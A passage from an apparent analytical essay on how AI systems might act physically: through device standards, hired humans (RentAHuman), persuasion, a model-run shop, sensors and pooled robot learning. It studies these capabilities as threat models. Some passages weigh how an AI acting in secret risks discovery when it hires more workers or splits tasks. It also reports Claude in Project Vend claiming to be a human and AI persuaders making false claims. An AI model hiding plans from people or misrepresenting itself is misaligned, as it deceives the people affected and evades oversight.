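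A common standard reduces the software needed to connect agents to devices. Connecting five kinds of agent to 20 kinds of device separately takes 100 connections, but a shared standard requires only 25 pieces of software, one for each kind of agent and device. Adding another kind of device then takes one more driver instead of five more connections. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University connected a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras in eight hours, a job that had typically taken weeks. They also deliberately created six faults, and the system blocked all six before anything moved.

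The standard doesn't make equipment cheaper, and it doesn't yet work with devices that have no programming interface. It also can't give a model physical understanding. When foam in protein samples caused errors at the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude kept retrying the same software command until researchers explained that the problem was physical. The owner's notes can help fill such gaps, for example by recording that a robot has wheels and must keep away from stairs. But Sharrock and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every such constraint for a more complicated machine.

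Safety limits have a similar weakness. A temperature limit prevents overheating, but it doesn't stop someone from making a dangerous substance at a permitted temperature. Two machines can also collide while each stays within its own limits. Anthropic says it is developing further safeguards against misuse and will build safety evaluations with its partners before making the standard open source. At the time of the preview, it had not published the technical specification or said who would govern the standard.

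### How far the evidence supports embodiment gain

Goemans and colleagues worry that testing a model alone will miss embodiment gain, the capability a model gets from physical sensors and actuators. They argue that the risks change too, because a false belief or a user's trick that once produced only bad text could now cause an accident. They cite robots that run on modern AI models as support, but they don't measure the gain.

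Some of the gain from giving a model a body is trivial. A model with no connection to a robot dog can't make it walk, so anything it does with the dog is a gain. We can't predict from this how large the gain will be on a task that matters. The gain also isn't always measured from zero, since a model without a robot can still tell a person where to kick the ball.

A proper measurement would need at least two models and two bodies, with every combination attempting the same physical tasks. Neither Butter-Bench nor Project Fetch did this. Project Fetch suggests, though, that the gain from a body depends heavily on the model, since Opus 4.1 couldn't connect to the dog on its own and Opus 4.7 connected within minutes. A measurement made with one model may therefore be badly out of date for the next. Project Fetch also gives some support to an objection that Goemans and colleagues consider, that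 progress in models may remain the main constraint. They reply that testing models is still necessary but isn't enough.

The software results are better evidence that a test can miss what a model could do in another set-up. A test of EngiWorld's four paired problems that used only the prescribed programs would have recorded no successes in 28 attempts. But they also show that adding a sensor can make a model perform worse, so a larger body doesn't guarantee a gain. The size of a software effect may not carry over to a robot, where wheels slip and a mistake may break the equipment.

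Developers could test models with some physical equipment before release, and a common hardware standard would make that cheaper for them and their customers. They still couldn't try every device a customer might own. A laboratory that connects a new instrument next year will change what its system can do, even if the model is the same one that passed the tests.

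## Acting through other people

An AI doesn't need a robot if it can pay somebody to do the job. Gray and Karnofsky both gave this reply to the objection that an AI has no hands. It answers the claim that software can have no physical effects, but it doesn't show how good a substitute a hired person is. A model that controls a motor can see the result almost at once, while a model that hires a plumber has to find one, explain the problem, agree on a price, wait for the visit and then check whether the repair worked.

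### What each step costs

Suppose the model that was testing tap water for lead now needs a sample from a flat in another city. Somebody has to go there, fill a vial and post it. Hiring that person takes money and time. It also reduces *fidelity*, because the person may not do exactly what the task requires, and increases *exposure*, because more people know about the job and more records of it exist.

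| Step | Money | Delay | Fidelity | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a person | Platform's fee | Minutes to days | Profiles may overstate skill | Everyone who reads the advert knows of the job |
| State the task | Almost nothing | Longer if the person has questions | The worker guesses whatever the instructions omit | The worker learns at least their own part |
| Pay or convince | The wage, or the cost of getting someone's attention | Until somebody agrees | People may agree without understanding | Payments and messages leave records |
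| Wait | Little | Travel and the work itself | Circumstances may change | The worker may talk to others |
| Check the result | Extra pay for proof, or a second worker | Another round of messages | A photo shows only what is in the frame | Photos and locations stay on file |

A person makes up for many of these drawbacks by thinking. The AI doesn't have to explain how to grip a vial or climb the stairs. In Ashby's terms, the worker acts as a regulator for the AI, so one sentence of instruction can produce an hour of well-controlled movement.

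But the worker may also use judgement where the model didn't want it. A test for lead often needs water that has stood in the pipes overnight. A careful person who doesn't know this may run the tap for a minute first to get a clean sample, and flush away much of the lead. The model couldn't detect this mistake from a photo of the full vial.

When an AI is doing something that people would stop if they knew about it, exposure could easily be the biggest drawback of acting through other people. Exposure hardly matters for a water test.

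### A marketplace for hiring people

Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani opened RentAHuman, a marketplace where software can hire people, on 1 February 2026. It now advertises the service with the slogan "Give your AI a body". A program can search for people by location and hourly rate, then write to one person or post a paid listing (Becher, 2026, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*). The worker sends proof of the job, typically a photo marked with a time or place, and the platform holds the payment until the requester's software accepts the proof.

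In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. The median price was $25 per worker, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars each, and the median listing had 29 applications. Ninety-nine listings (32.7 per cent) came through either the site's programming interface or a standard connection for AI agents.

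That doesn't show that an AI decided to hire anyone in those 99 cases. A person can use the programming interface directly, or tell an agent exactly what to post. Mehta and Deshkumar found signs of automation, including one account that had posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Few people write job adverts that fast, but a simple script can post them without any AI. The 32.7 per cent may also be too low as a measure of automation, since a program that operates an ordinary web browser looks like a person. The site's labels don't help, because the requester is labelled "human" in 300 of the 303 listings.

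At the time, 168 of the listings were open, 50 cancelled, 39 assigned to a worker, 37 completed and nine partly filled. Of the 37 completed listings, 35 had no worker recorded in any of the places on offer. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that requesters got applicants to do the work and then closed the listing without paying. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it, sent a screenshot and was never accepted or paid. A single attempt can't show how common this is, and some requesters may have closed listings they no longer needed. Either way, a listing marked "completed" isn't good evidence that somebody did the job and got paid. The researchers also judged that some listings sought help with fraud and other abuse, much of which simple screening could have caught.

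According to Becher, the site had more than 590,000 workers and 11,300 advertised jobs by March, and Tani said workers had completed over 5,500 jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar think the site counts every opening as a job, so one advert for 500 people counts as 500 jobs. The number of separate jobs may therefore be much smaller.

### Who was doing the hiring

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered himself on the site for $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that when he applied for jobs himself, an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI start-up. When he hesitated, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours. Rogers came to see the site as a way to generate publicity for AI, with start-up founders micromanaging bots that were supposed to be autonomous.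 According to Futurism, holding up signs in public became the site's typical job, and one man in Tokyo held a poster saying that an AI had hired him to hold it.

Researchers who spoke to Nature were sceptical too, according to The Debrief's *Are AI Agents Hiring Humans to Do ‘Meatspace’ Tasks*. Chris Benner of the University of California, Santa Cruz, said that people had built the agents, told them what to hire for and paid the bills. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought that people could use AI to hire through any such website, and that this one had just made it a little easier.

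Wellman's point matters more for the no-hands objection than the doubts about RentAHuman do, because if software can hire people through ordinary websites, it could still do so if RentAHuman failed. RentAHuman is reasonable evidence that software can go through the steps of hiring a person, but poor evidence that any AI has yet hired someone for a purpose of its own.

### What workers have to prove

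A photo or a message from a worker is a sensor reading, and providing it can be a burden on the worker. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings as they stood on 31 May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman. Two people coded each listing separately, and a third settled their disagreements. Physical action appeared in 48.5 per cent of the listings, written confirmation in 57.8 per cent, a photo in 37.1 per cent and proof of the worker's identity in 30.9 per cent. About a fifth called for work, availability or evidence on several separate occasions.

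These figures describe what requesters asked for, and requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779 listings. YeckehZaare found no clear link between how much proof requesters demanded and how many applications a listing received, after allowing for how long it had been online.

The site labelled some requesters as agents or bots, and 75 per cent of their listings involved physical action, compared with 45 per cent of listings from requesters labelled human. This is consistent with software hiring people mainly for things it can't do itself. But nobody has verified the labels, and the 72 listings from supposed agents or bots appeared under only 20 names, so a few busy accounts could have produced the difference.

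More proof doesn't always make a check better. Someone collecting a water sample can prove their identity, their location and the time they filled the vial without revealing that they ran the tap first.

### Advice in unskilled hands

Taking a photo needs no training. For harder jobs, the AI's knowledge is useful only if the person can put it into practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and the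 assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent).

With so few successes, the result is very uncertain. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success to a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the other group to succeed. At the low rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial gives no good reason to think the models helped people finish, but it can't rule out a substantial benefit.

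Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the people with language models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of those without, though that difference could be chance. The group with models also completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps at a higher rate. In an analysis designed after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

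The models helped most where participants could follow a procedure step by step. The models often gave wrong answers in a task that required choosing the right pieces of DNA and chemicals. People with language models made their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but they asked for the correct materials about as often. An expert might have noticed the mistakes, but a novice may not know enough to doubt the answer or ask the question that would expose the error.

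The models also depended on people to report what happened at the bench. Forty per cent of the people with language models never uploaded a picture, so the models had only what these novices chose to type. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because someone who has never handled living cells learns more from watching another person do it than from reading about it.

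These people were willing intermediaries who were paid, attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, and could try again as often as they liked. Willingness clearly isn't enough for this kind of work. However, the trial didn't test what would happen with an AI in charge, because the participants decided when to ask for help and what to do with the answer. An AI directing them could demand a photo after every step. For most jobs, it could also hire somebody who already had the skill, as people do when they call a plumber.

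The models tested are also old. The trial ran from June to August 2025, mostly with systems such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Current models make different mistakes, and probably fewer, and many people have had another year of practice using AI models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do.

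### Persuading people by text

An AI without money can still try to persuade people to help it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues that first appeared in June 2026, compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

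The AIs were leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with instructions to persuade by supplying information. The best human persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000. This table shows how far each human group moved opinion compared with the control conversations, and how much further the AIs moved it, in points on the 100-point scale:

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
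|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics themselves. They still lost after coaching that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

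The coached debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The debaters drew level only when the researchers made the models write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. As in the SWE-agent experiment, only the interface had changed. Most of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write in the time, which depends on its body as much as its mind.

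The slower AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. The total number of claims predicted a group's persuasiveness better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, which is useful to an AI trying to mislead people, though accuracy varied widely between the models.

The fourth experiment tested whether a conversation could change what people do as well as what they think. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversations, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

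Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that AI can outperform trained people at persuasion. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests. Giving a few pence to a children's charity hardly counts as that, so their prediction is still open.

The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered questions about their opinions, a median of ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading wouldn't matter if an AI needed one small favour immediately, but if it needed somebody's help for a year, both the AI and its opponents would have to keep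 persuading that person.

An AI also has to get people's attention before it can act through them. Study participants had chosen to take part and earned about £12 an hour. In the donation experiment, the median conversation lasted ten minutes, so a participant was paid about £2 for it, nearly ten times what the AI added to the average gift. Outside a study, an AI has to get strangers to read its messages, and it may be competing with friends and colleagues they already trust.

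### A shop with a model in charge

Running a business means hiring, ordering, persuading and checking every day. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Under the instructions quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, the model had to make a profit by stocking popular products and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers over the office chat system, but it needed people to make the goods and bring them to the office.

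The model was good at finding suppliers for unusual products that the staff requested, but much worse at dealing with the staff. It lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. According to Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), it had also claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model to run such a business.

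The business had become profitable by the second phase, which had Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, better tools and new shops in New York and London. The Decoder reports that it was still prone to manipulation and legal mistakes. In a separate experiment, Anthropic had Claude agents bargain over employees' real belongings without asking the employees to approve the deals. The company ran the market four times and carried out the deals from one of the runs.

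These projects are better evidence than RentAHuman that a model can make its own decisions about real trade. But Anthropic had set up the shop and the market, and it employed many of the customers. A model starting a business among strangers would have to set up its own place to trade and find its own customers.

The tungsten cubes also show a weakness of acting through people instead of motors. The people an AI tries to influence can try to influence it in return, for example by arguing for a discount, and some of them will be better at it or more persistent.

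### Ten errands in a row

Most plans need more than one errand. Suppose a plan has ten tasks, a hired person does each one correctly 95 per cent of the time, and one mistake ruins the whole plan. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten tasks succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Now suppose the model catches half of the failures and gets them put right. Each task then succeeds 97.5 per cent of the time, and the chance for the whole plan rises to

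0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.78.

Checking helps a lot, but the plan still fails more than one time in five. The 95 per cent figure is an assumption and may be far too high for skilled work. Novices with language models succeeded at growing cells 69 per cent of the time, and at that rate ten tasks in a row would all succeed about 2 per cent of the time.

Another way to improve the odds is to hire two people for every task. If only one of them needs to succeed and their mistakes are independent, both fail only once in 400 times, and the whole plan works about 97.5 per cent of the time. This doubles the wages, and it doesn't help when the mistake is in the instructions, because two people who got the same incomplete message about the water sample may both run the tap.

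An AI that hires more people to carry out a plan also gives more people the chance to become suspicious. Suppose each worker has a 2 per cent chance of reporting that something looks wrong. The chance of at least one report is about 18 per cent with ten workers and about 33 per cent with 20. If the plan is honest, a report may help by revealing a mistake. If the AI needs secrecy, hiring fewer people would lower the risk of discovery but make the plan more likely to fail.

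Splitting a job into small, innocent-looking parts doesn't remove this problem. Each worker knows less about the job's purpose, but the plan has more steps that can go wrong, and workers who don't know what a task is for are more likely to guess wrong when the instructions have gaps.

Intermediaries suit ordinary jobs that can wait a few days and are easy to check and cheap to redo, such as collecting a parcel, photographing a building or replacing a pipe. An AI with a modest budget could probably get many such jobs done.

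Human helpers are a poor choice when the AI itself has to correct an error every second, because each round of messages takes minutes at best. The AI can instead hire someone to make the corrections, such as an experienced machine operator, but then it depends on that person's judgement as well as their physical work. This is a particular problem for a job that people would refuse if they understood it, because a skilled technician can often tell what the equipment is for, while a courier may have no idea what is in the box.

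## What more sensors and pooled experience add

An AI that can pay one person to fill a vial with tap water can pay a hundred people to fill a hundred vials. The people it hires are sensors as well as actuators, and cameras and log files are even easier to add. How much the AI learns from the extra readings depends on what they measure.

Suppose the model that was looking for lead now has to check a whole block of flats. Testing the same vial ten times would reduce the effect of random errors in the test. Testing one vial from each of ten flats would show whether the water from other taps contains lead. The model could also ask someone to run a tap for five minutes and test the water before and after. That is an experiment, because the model changes something and looks at the result. If the lead level falls, the lead probably comes from pipes near the tap, which the model couldn't have learned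 by testing the first vial again.

### Averaging many readings

A sensor's error varies from one reading to the next. If the sensor is right on average, its *variance*, written s², is the average of its squared errors. Averaging n readings divides the variance by n if their errors are unrelated, because readings that are too high partly offset those that are too low.

Errors are often related, though. Ten thermometers on the same sunny wall will all read high at noon. The correlation r between two sensors' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. *Integration of cortical population signals for visual perception*, a study of how nerve cells contribute to sight, uses a formula in which the sum of n equally noisy signals has the variance

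ns² + n(n − 1)rs².

The first part comes from each signal's own noise and the second from the noise that each pair shares. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Adding sensors shrinks only the part that is divided by n. For sensors with s² = 1, the results are:

| Number of sensors | Variance if errors are unrelated | Variance if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
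| 10 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.109 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | about 0.101 |

If the sensors' errors have a correlation of only 0.1, the variance never falls below 0.1, so a thousand of these sensors are slightly worse than ten with unrelated errors. If the correlation is 0.5, no number of sensors can beat two with unrelated errors.

Animals have the same problem. Researchers often found that single nerve cells in the visual system detected weak signals as well as the whole animal did, which was puzzling because combining many cells should let the brain do better. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* discusses one explanation, that the cells share much of their noise. *The Functional Microarchitecture of the Mouse Barrel Cortex* reports that cells in the part of a mouse's brain that handles touch from its whiskers were so highly correlated that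 averaging over them was unlikely to improve detection.

Shared errors matter less for some purposes than for others. *Noise correlations in neural ensemble activity*, a study of how the brain represents an animal's position, explains that shared noise limits what a large group of cells can convey only if the noise resembles the signal. If thermometers in two neighbouring rooms both read a degree high, the difference between their readings is still correct. When each thermometer's error has variance s² and the two errors have correlation r, the variance of the difference is 2s²(1 − r), so a higher correlation makes the comparison more precise.

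To get a better average, an AI should therefore add a sensor that goes wrong in a different way from the ones it has. If its thermometers are all in the sun, one more in the shade will help more than another hundred in the sun. The same applies to how an AI interprets its readings. If copies of one model examine a thousand photographs of water pipes and the model mistakes a certain grey plastic for lead, the copies will probably agree with each other and be wrong about every pipe made of that plastic.

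### Where to put the next sensor

Although correlated errors are a nuisance, correlation between the things being measured lets a few sensors cover a large area. If flats on the same riser tend to have similar water, a reading from the third floor is also evidence about the fourth.

Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008), in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, studied where to place sensors, using data that included temperatures from 54 sensors in a Berkeley laboratory. One common method puts each new sensor wherever the temperature is most uncertain. This tends to put sensors along the walls, where part of the area each one covers lies outside the room. Krause and colleagues instead chose the places whose readings would most reduce uncertainty about the temperatures at unmeasured places, as measured by mutual information.

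Finding the best set of sensor positions is hard because there are so many combinations. *Submodularity of the expected information gain in infinite-dimensional linear inverse problems* (2026) gives the example of choosing 20 positions out of 100, which would mean comparing more than 10²⁰ sets. A *greedy* method picks the single best position, then the best one to add to it, and so on. That takes 1,810 comparisons, with 100 for the first sensor, 99 for the second, and so on down to 81 for the last. Krause and colleagues proved that a method of this kind gets at least about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the best possible score on their measure.

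The greedy method works this well because of a property called *submodularity*, or diminishing returns. Krause and Guestrin (2007), in *Near-Optimal Observation Selection Using Submodular Functions*, explain that an extra sensor improves a small network more than a big one. If F measures how good a set of sensors is, and the small set A is part of the larger set B, then for any further sensor x

F(A and x) − F(A) ≥ F(B and x) − F(B).

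*Efficient Informative Sensing using Multiple Robots* (2014) applies the same rule to robots that choose where to take measurements and can each travel only a limited distance. The more places the robots have visited, the less they learn from the next one. A tenth robot may still be worth having because it can reach somewhere the others can't, or get somewhere sooner, but it will usually add less than the second did.

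*A brief note on submodular optimization* (2025) shows that returns may not diminish when the sensors' errors are correlated, because one sensor can make another more useful. In the lead test, suppose a faulty kit adds the same unknown amount to every result. Testing a vial of pure water reveals only that amount, so the model can't learn anything about the tap water from that test alone. The test becomes useful once the model also has the result for the tap water, because it can then subtract the kit's error and get the right answer.

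The greedy method can also do badly when somebody is trying to avoid the sensors. Suppose a building has two doors, and a guard can afford two of three cameras. Two of the cameras each give a clear view of one door, and the third gives a blurred view of both. If the guard adds cameras one at a time to improve the worst view, the blurred one comes first, because either of the others would leave a door unwatched. The second camera then gives a clear view of only one door, and a burglar who knows this will use the other. Choosing the two clear cameras together would have given a clear view of both doors.

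### Information that changes nothing

A sensor reading has value for a decision only if it could change what somebody does, however much information it contains.

Suppose a householder thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a pipe is lead. Replacing it costs $1,000. Leaving a lead pipe does harm that the householder values at $3,000, and leaving any other pipe does no harm. Without a test, leaving the pipe costs 0.2 × $3,000 = $600 on average, which is less than $1,000, so the householder should leave it. With a perfect test, the householder would replace the pipe only if it was lead, at an average cost of 0.2 × $1,000 = $200. The test is therefore worth up to $400.

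Now suppose the only test available is right 60 per cent of the time, whatever the pipe is made of. A result of "lead" raises the chance that the pipe is lead from 20 to about 27 per cent, but replacing the pipe makes sense only if the chance is above one in three. The test provides some information but is worth nothing, because the householder would leave the pipe after either result. The perfect test would also be worthless if the landlord had forbidden any work on the pipes and there was no other way to avoid the water. This is one reason an AI with a thousand cameras and two possible responses would waste most of what it saw, as Ashby's law implies.

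The rule is easy to apply too narrowly, because the action may come later or someone else may take it. A map of the pipes may save a week next year even if it is useless today, and an AI that can't mend a pipe could sell the map to a plumber. Some information is also worthless until it is complete. Half the combination to a safe may not open it, but having that half makes the other half very valuable.

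A mind therefore has some reason to collect information before it knows what it will want to do. It still has to weigh the drawbacks of taking each reading, which for an AI acting in secret include the risk of being noticed.

### Three frames of a falling apple

A clever enough mind might hardly need more sensors. In *That Alien Message*, a short story from May 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people greatly underestimate how much a mind could infer from very little data.

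In the story, the average person is about as clever as today's very able people, and Einsteins are common. One day the stars begin to flicker, one star at a time, about once a second. Each flicker is either bright or dim, so it carries at most one bit. After a month and a half the flickering stops, having sent

32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits.

The world's scientists notice that the message is structured as a grid. After years of work, one of their two leading theories is that it is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. Ten years later a second grid arrives and supports that theory. A third shows how the objects accelerate. The fourth adds little, and the next few look almost exactly as the scientists expected.

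Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very inefficient use of what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple by webcam would be actively considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might not be the favourite theory. A later summary, reproduced in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, makes the more modest claim that a huge team of people could work out something like Galileo's account of falling objects from one or two frames.

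He accepts that there are limits. On average, one more bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. A message that repeats itself contains no more information than its compressed version, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity gives no information about it. But he thinks these limits are so far above what people achieve that they offer no reassurance. He has a point if we consider only the numbers, since twenty perfectly chosen bits can pick out one possibility in about a million, and the first grid has over four million bits.

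A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in April 2023 that the first few frames rule out a great many possible worlds, but later frames soon add much less. Once a mind has worked out from 20 frames that the apple falls with constant acceleration, it learns very little from the twenty-first. More pixels don't necessarily help either, since an excellent camera with its lens cap on records no more of the room than a toy camera does.

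titotal's stronger objection is that the frames don't contain the facts that would settle the matter. Newton's theory says that all masses attract one another, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move together. The pull between them is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the eighteenth century with heavy balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Evidence that favoured Einstein's theory over Newton's came from tiny irregularities in the orbit of Mercury and from starlight passing close to the Sun during an eclipse. None of that is visible in a video of an apple.

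The logic is clearest in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing one's beliefs in the light of evidence. For two theories A and B and some data D,

P(A given D) / P(B given D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D given A) / P(D given B)].

If both theories predict the same three frames, the last bracket equals 1, and the frames don't change the odds between the theories. Extra thinking can show that two theories don't really predict the same thing, or that one is simpler than it looked, but it can't separate theories that make identical predictions for the available data. titotal illustrates this by revealing that the apple and grass pictures in the essay were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor general relativity.

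The two are arguing about slightly different claims. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would think general relativity fairly likely, but admits that Yudkowsky might only have meant that it would invent the equations, which is much easier. For example, titotal points out that the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, where a dropped apple would look the same. Einstein started from this similarity between gravity and acceleration, so a clever mind might well get from the apple to his idea, but the apple would give it no evidence that the idea was true.

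Titotal has the better argument about what a mind could *know*. Yudkowsky is right that a better mind gets more out of the same data, and titotal agrees that an AI with the same experimental results could do physics far faster than people did. Their arguments apply to different gaps in an AI's knowledge. A language model has read about Cavendish's experiment, so it doesn't need to rediscover gravity from an apple, but it can't learn from reading how much lead is in a particular tap that nobody has tested.

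Working out where someone took a photograph is a more ordinary case. A street scene may contain road markings, plants, shadows and half a shop sign, and a mind that knows enough about the world can combine them into a good guess. Most people miss clues like these, so a better mind could do much better than they do. But a photograph of a plain white wall could come from millions of buildings. If nothing in it varies from one building to another, even the best mind can only guess the most likely country. It could do much better with a second photograph, taken facing the other way.

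The people in Yudkowsky's story eventually do something similar. They learn to signal to the aliens and gain access to the aliens' version of the internet, where they read a few physics papers and learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens had. They also pay someone to mix the contents of some vials. Even in a story about how much thought can do without data, they rely on others' experiments and physical work to finish the job.

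### Fourteen arms and one model

As Held and Hein's kittens showed, some skills come only from moving and seeing the result. One robot learns slowly this way because it can make only one attempt at a time. In *fleet learning*, many robots share their experience:

1. Each robot tries the task and records what its camera saw, how it moved and whether it succeeded.
2. One model trains on the records from all the robots.
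3. Every robot receives the updated model.
4. The robots use it to make more attempts, and the process repeats.

Levine, Pastor and colleagues did this at Google with six to 14 robot arms at a time (*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, 2016). Over two months, the arms made more than 800,000 attempts to pick household and office objects out of bins. At the same rate, one arm would have needed between one and just over two years. People switched the system on and changed the objects, and the robots did the rest, including checking whether each attempt had succeeded.

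The arms began by moving at random and picked something up 10 to 30 per cent of the time. From these attempts, a neural network learned to estimate the chance that a movement would end in a successful grasp. An arm could then compare many possible movements and choose the most promising one, looking and choosing again two to five times a second. Levine and colleagues updated the network four times during the two months. By the end, the arms succeeded about 70 per cent of the time, even though they still made one decision in ten at random to keep exploring.

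To see how much the amount of experience mattered, the researchers trained versions of the network on only the earlier attempts. They then tested each version on new objects, removing each object from the bin once the arm had grasped it:

| Share of the attempts used | Failures in the first 30 grasps |
|---|---|
| About 12% | 47.5% |
| 25% | 36.7% |
| 50% | 25.0% |
| 100% | 17.5% |

More experience clearly helped, with diminishing returns. Going from an eighth of the data to a quarter, about 100,000 more attempts, cut the failure rate by roughly 11 percentage points. The last 400,000 attempts cut it by 7.5 points, or nine of the 120 grasps in each test. The later attempts also came from better versions of the network and involved more movements each, so the table doesn't show what the same number of extra random attempts would have done.

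Looking while acting also mattered. An arm that looked at the bin once, planned a grasp and carried it out without looking again failed 33.7 per cent of the time, although its network had the same design and training data as that of the arm that kept looking. Removing the feedback therefore raised the failure rate more than removing half the experience did, so pooled experience improved the arm's control but did not replace feedback.

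The arms' cameras pointed in slightly different directions and their grippers wore down unevenly. This was useful because the network had to learn to cope with such differences instead of relying on one exact set-up. In terms of the averaging formula, errors in data from 14 slightly different arms are less correlated than errors in the same amount of data from one arm.

Fleet learning lets robots share a physical skill without each having to learn it separately. Fourteen human apprentices each have to learn to handle a sponge, and what one of them learns has to be explained to the others. When one of the robot arms discovered something about sponges, the others received it in the next update. Levine and colleagues found that their system had learned to pinch soft objects in the middle but to put its fingers on either side of hard ones. A fifteenth arm of the same kind could have started with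 that knowledge.

### Learning from other kinds of robot

Levine and colleagues didn't expect their network to transfer easily to robots that differed much from the ones it had learned on. That is a serious restriction, because most laboratories have only a few robots and no single type of robot has produced nearly as much data as language models learn from.

In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories and converted them into one format. The combined dataset contains over a million recorded movements by 22 types of robot, from single arms to four-legged machines. Their experiments used data from nine types of arm, which was all the data they had collected by then.

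Different robots have different sensors and action spaces, so the first problem was to describe them all in the same way. For each robot, O'Neill and colleagues picked one camera view and expressed every action as seven numbers for the gripper. The numbers were positions for some robots and speeds for others, so the same seven numbers could produce quite different movements. The model had to infer from the image which kind of robot it was controlling.

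The researchers trained two existing designs on the pooled data. RT-1 is a small network built for robots, and RT-2 is a much larger one built on a model trained on images and text from the web. The versions trained on data from all nine types of robot are called RT-1-X and RT-2-X. Pooling worked well for robots with little data of their own. On these, RT-1-X beat the original laboratory's method on four out of five sets of tasks, and its average success rate was 50 per cent higher.

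Where a robot already had plenty of data, the results were mixed:

| Model | Robot data used in training | Google's robot | WidowX arm, Stanford | WidowX arm, Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | That robot's own | 92% | 40% | 30% |
| RT-1-X | Nine types of robot | 73% | 27% | 27% |
| RT-2-X | Nine types of robot | 91% | 50% | 30% |

Learning from other robots made the small network worse in all three tests. O'Neill and colleagues think it was too small to absorb so much varied data. The large network, with more than 1,500 times as many adjustable numbers, did about as well as the specialist in two tests and better in the third. It had also been trained on data from the web, so the table doesn't show how much of its advantage over the small network came from size alone.

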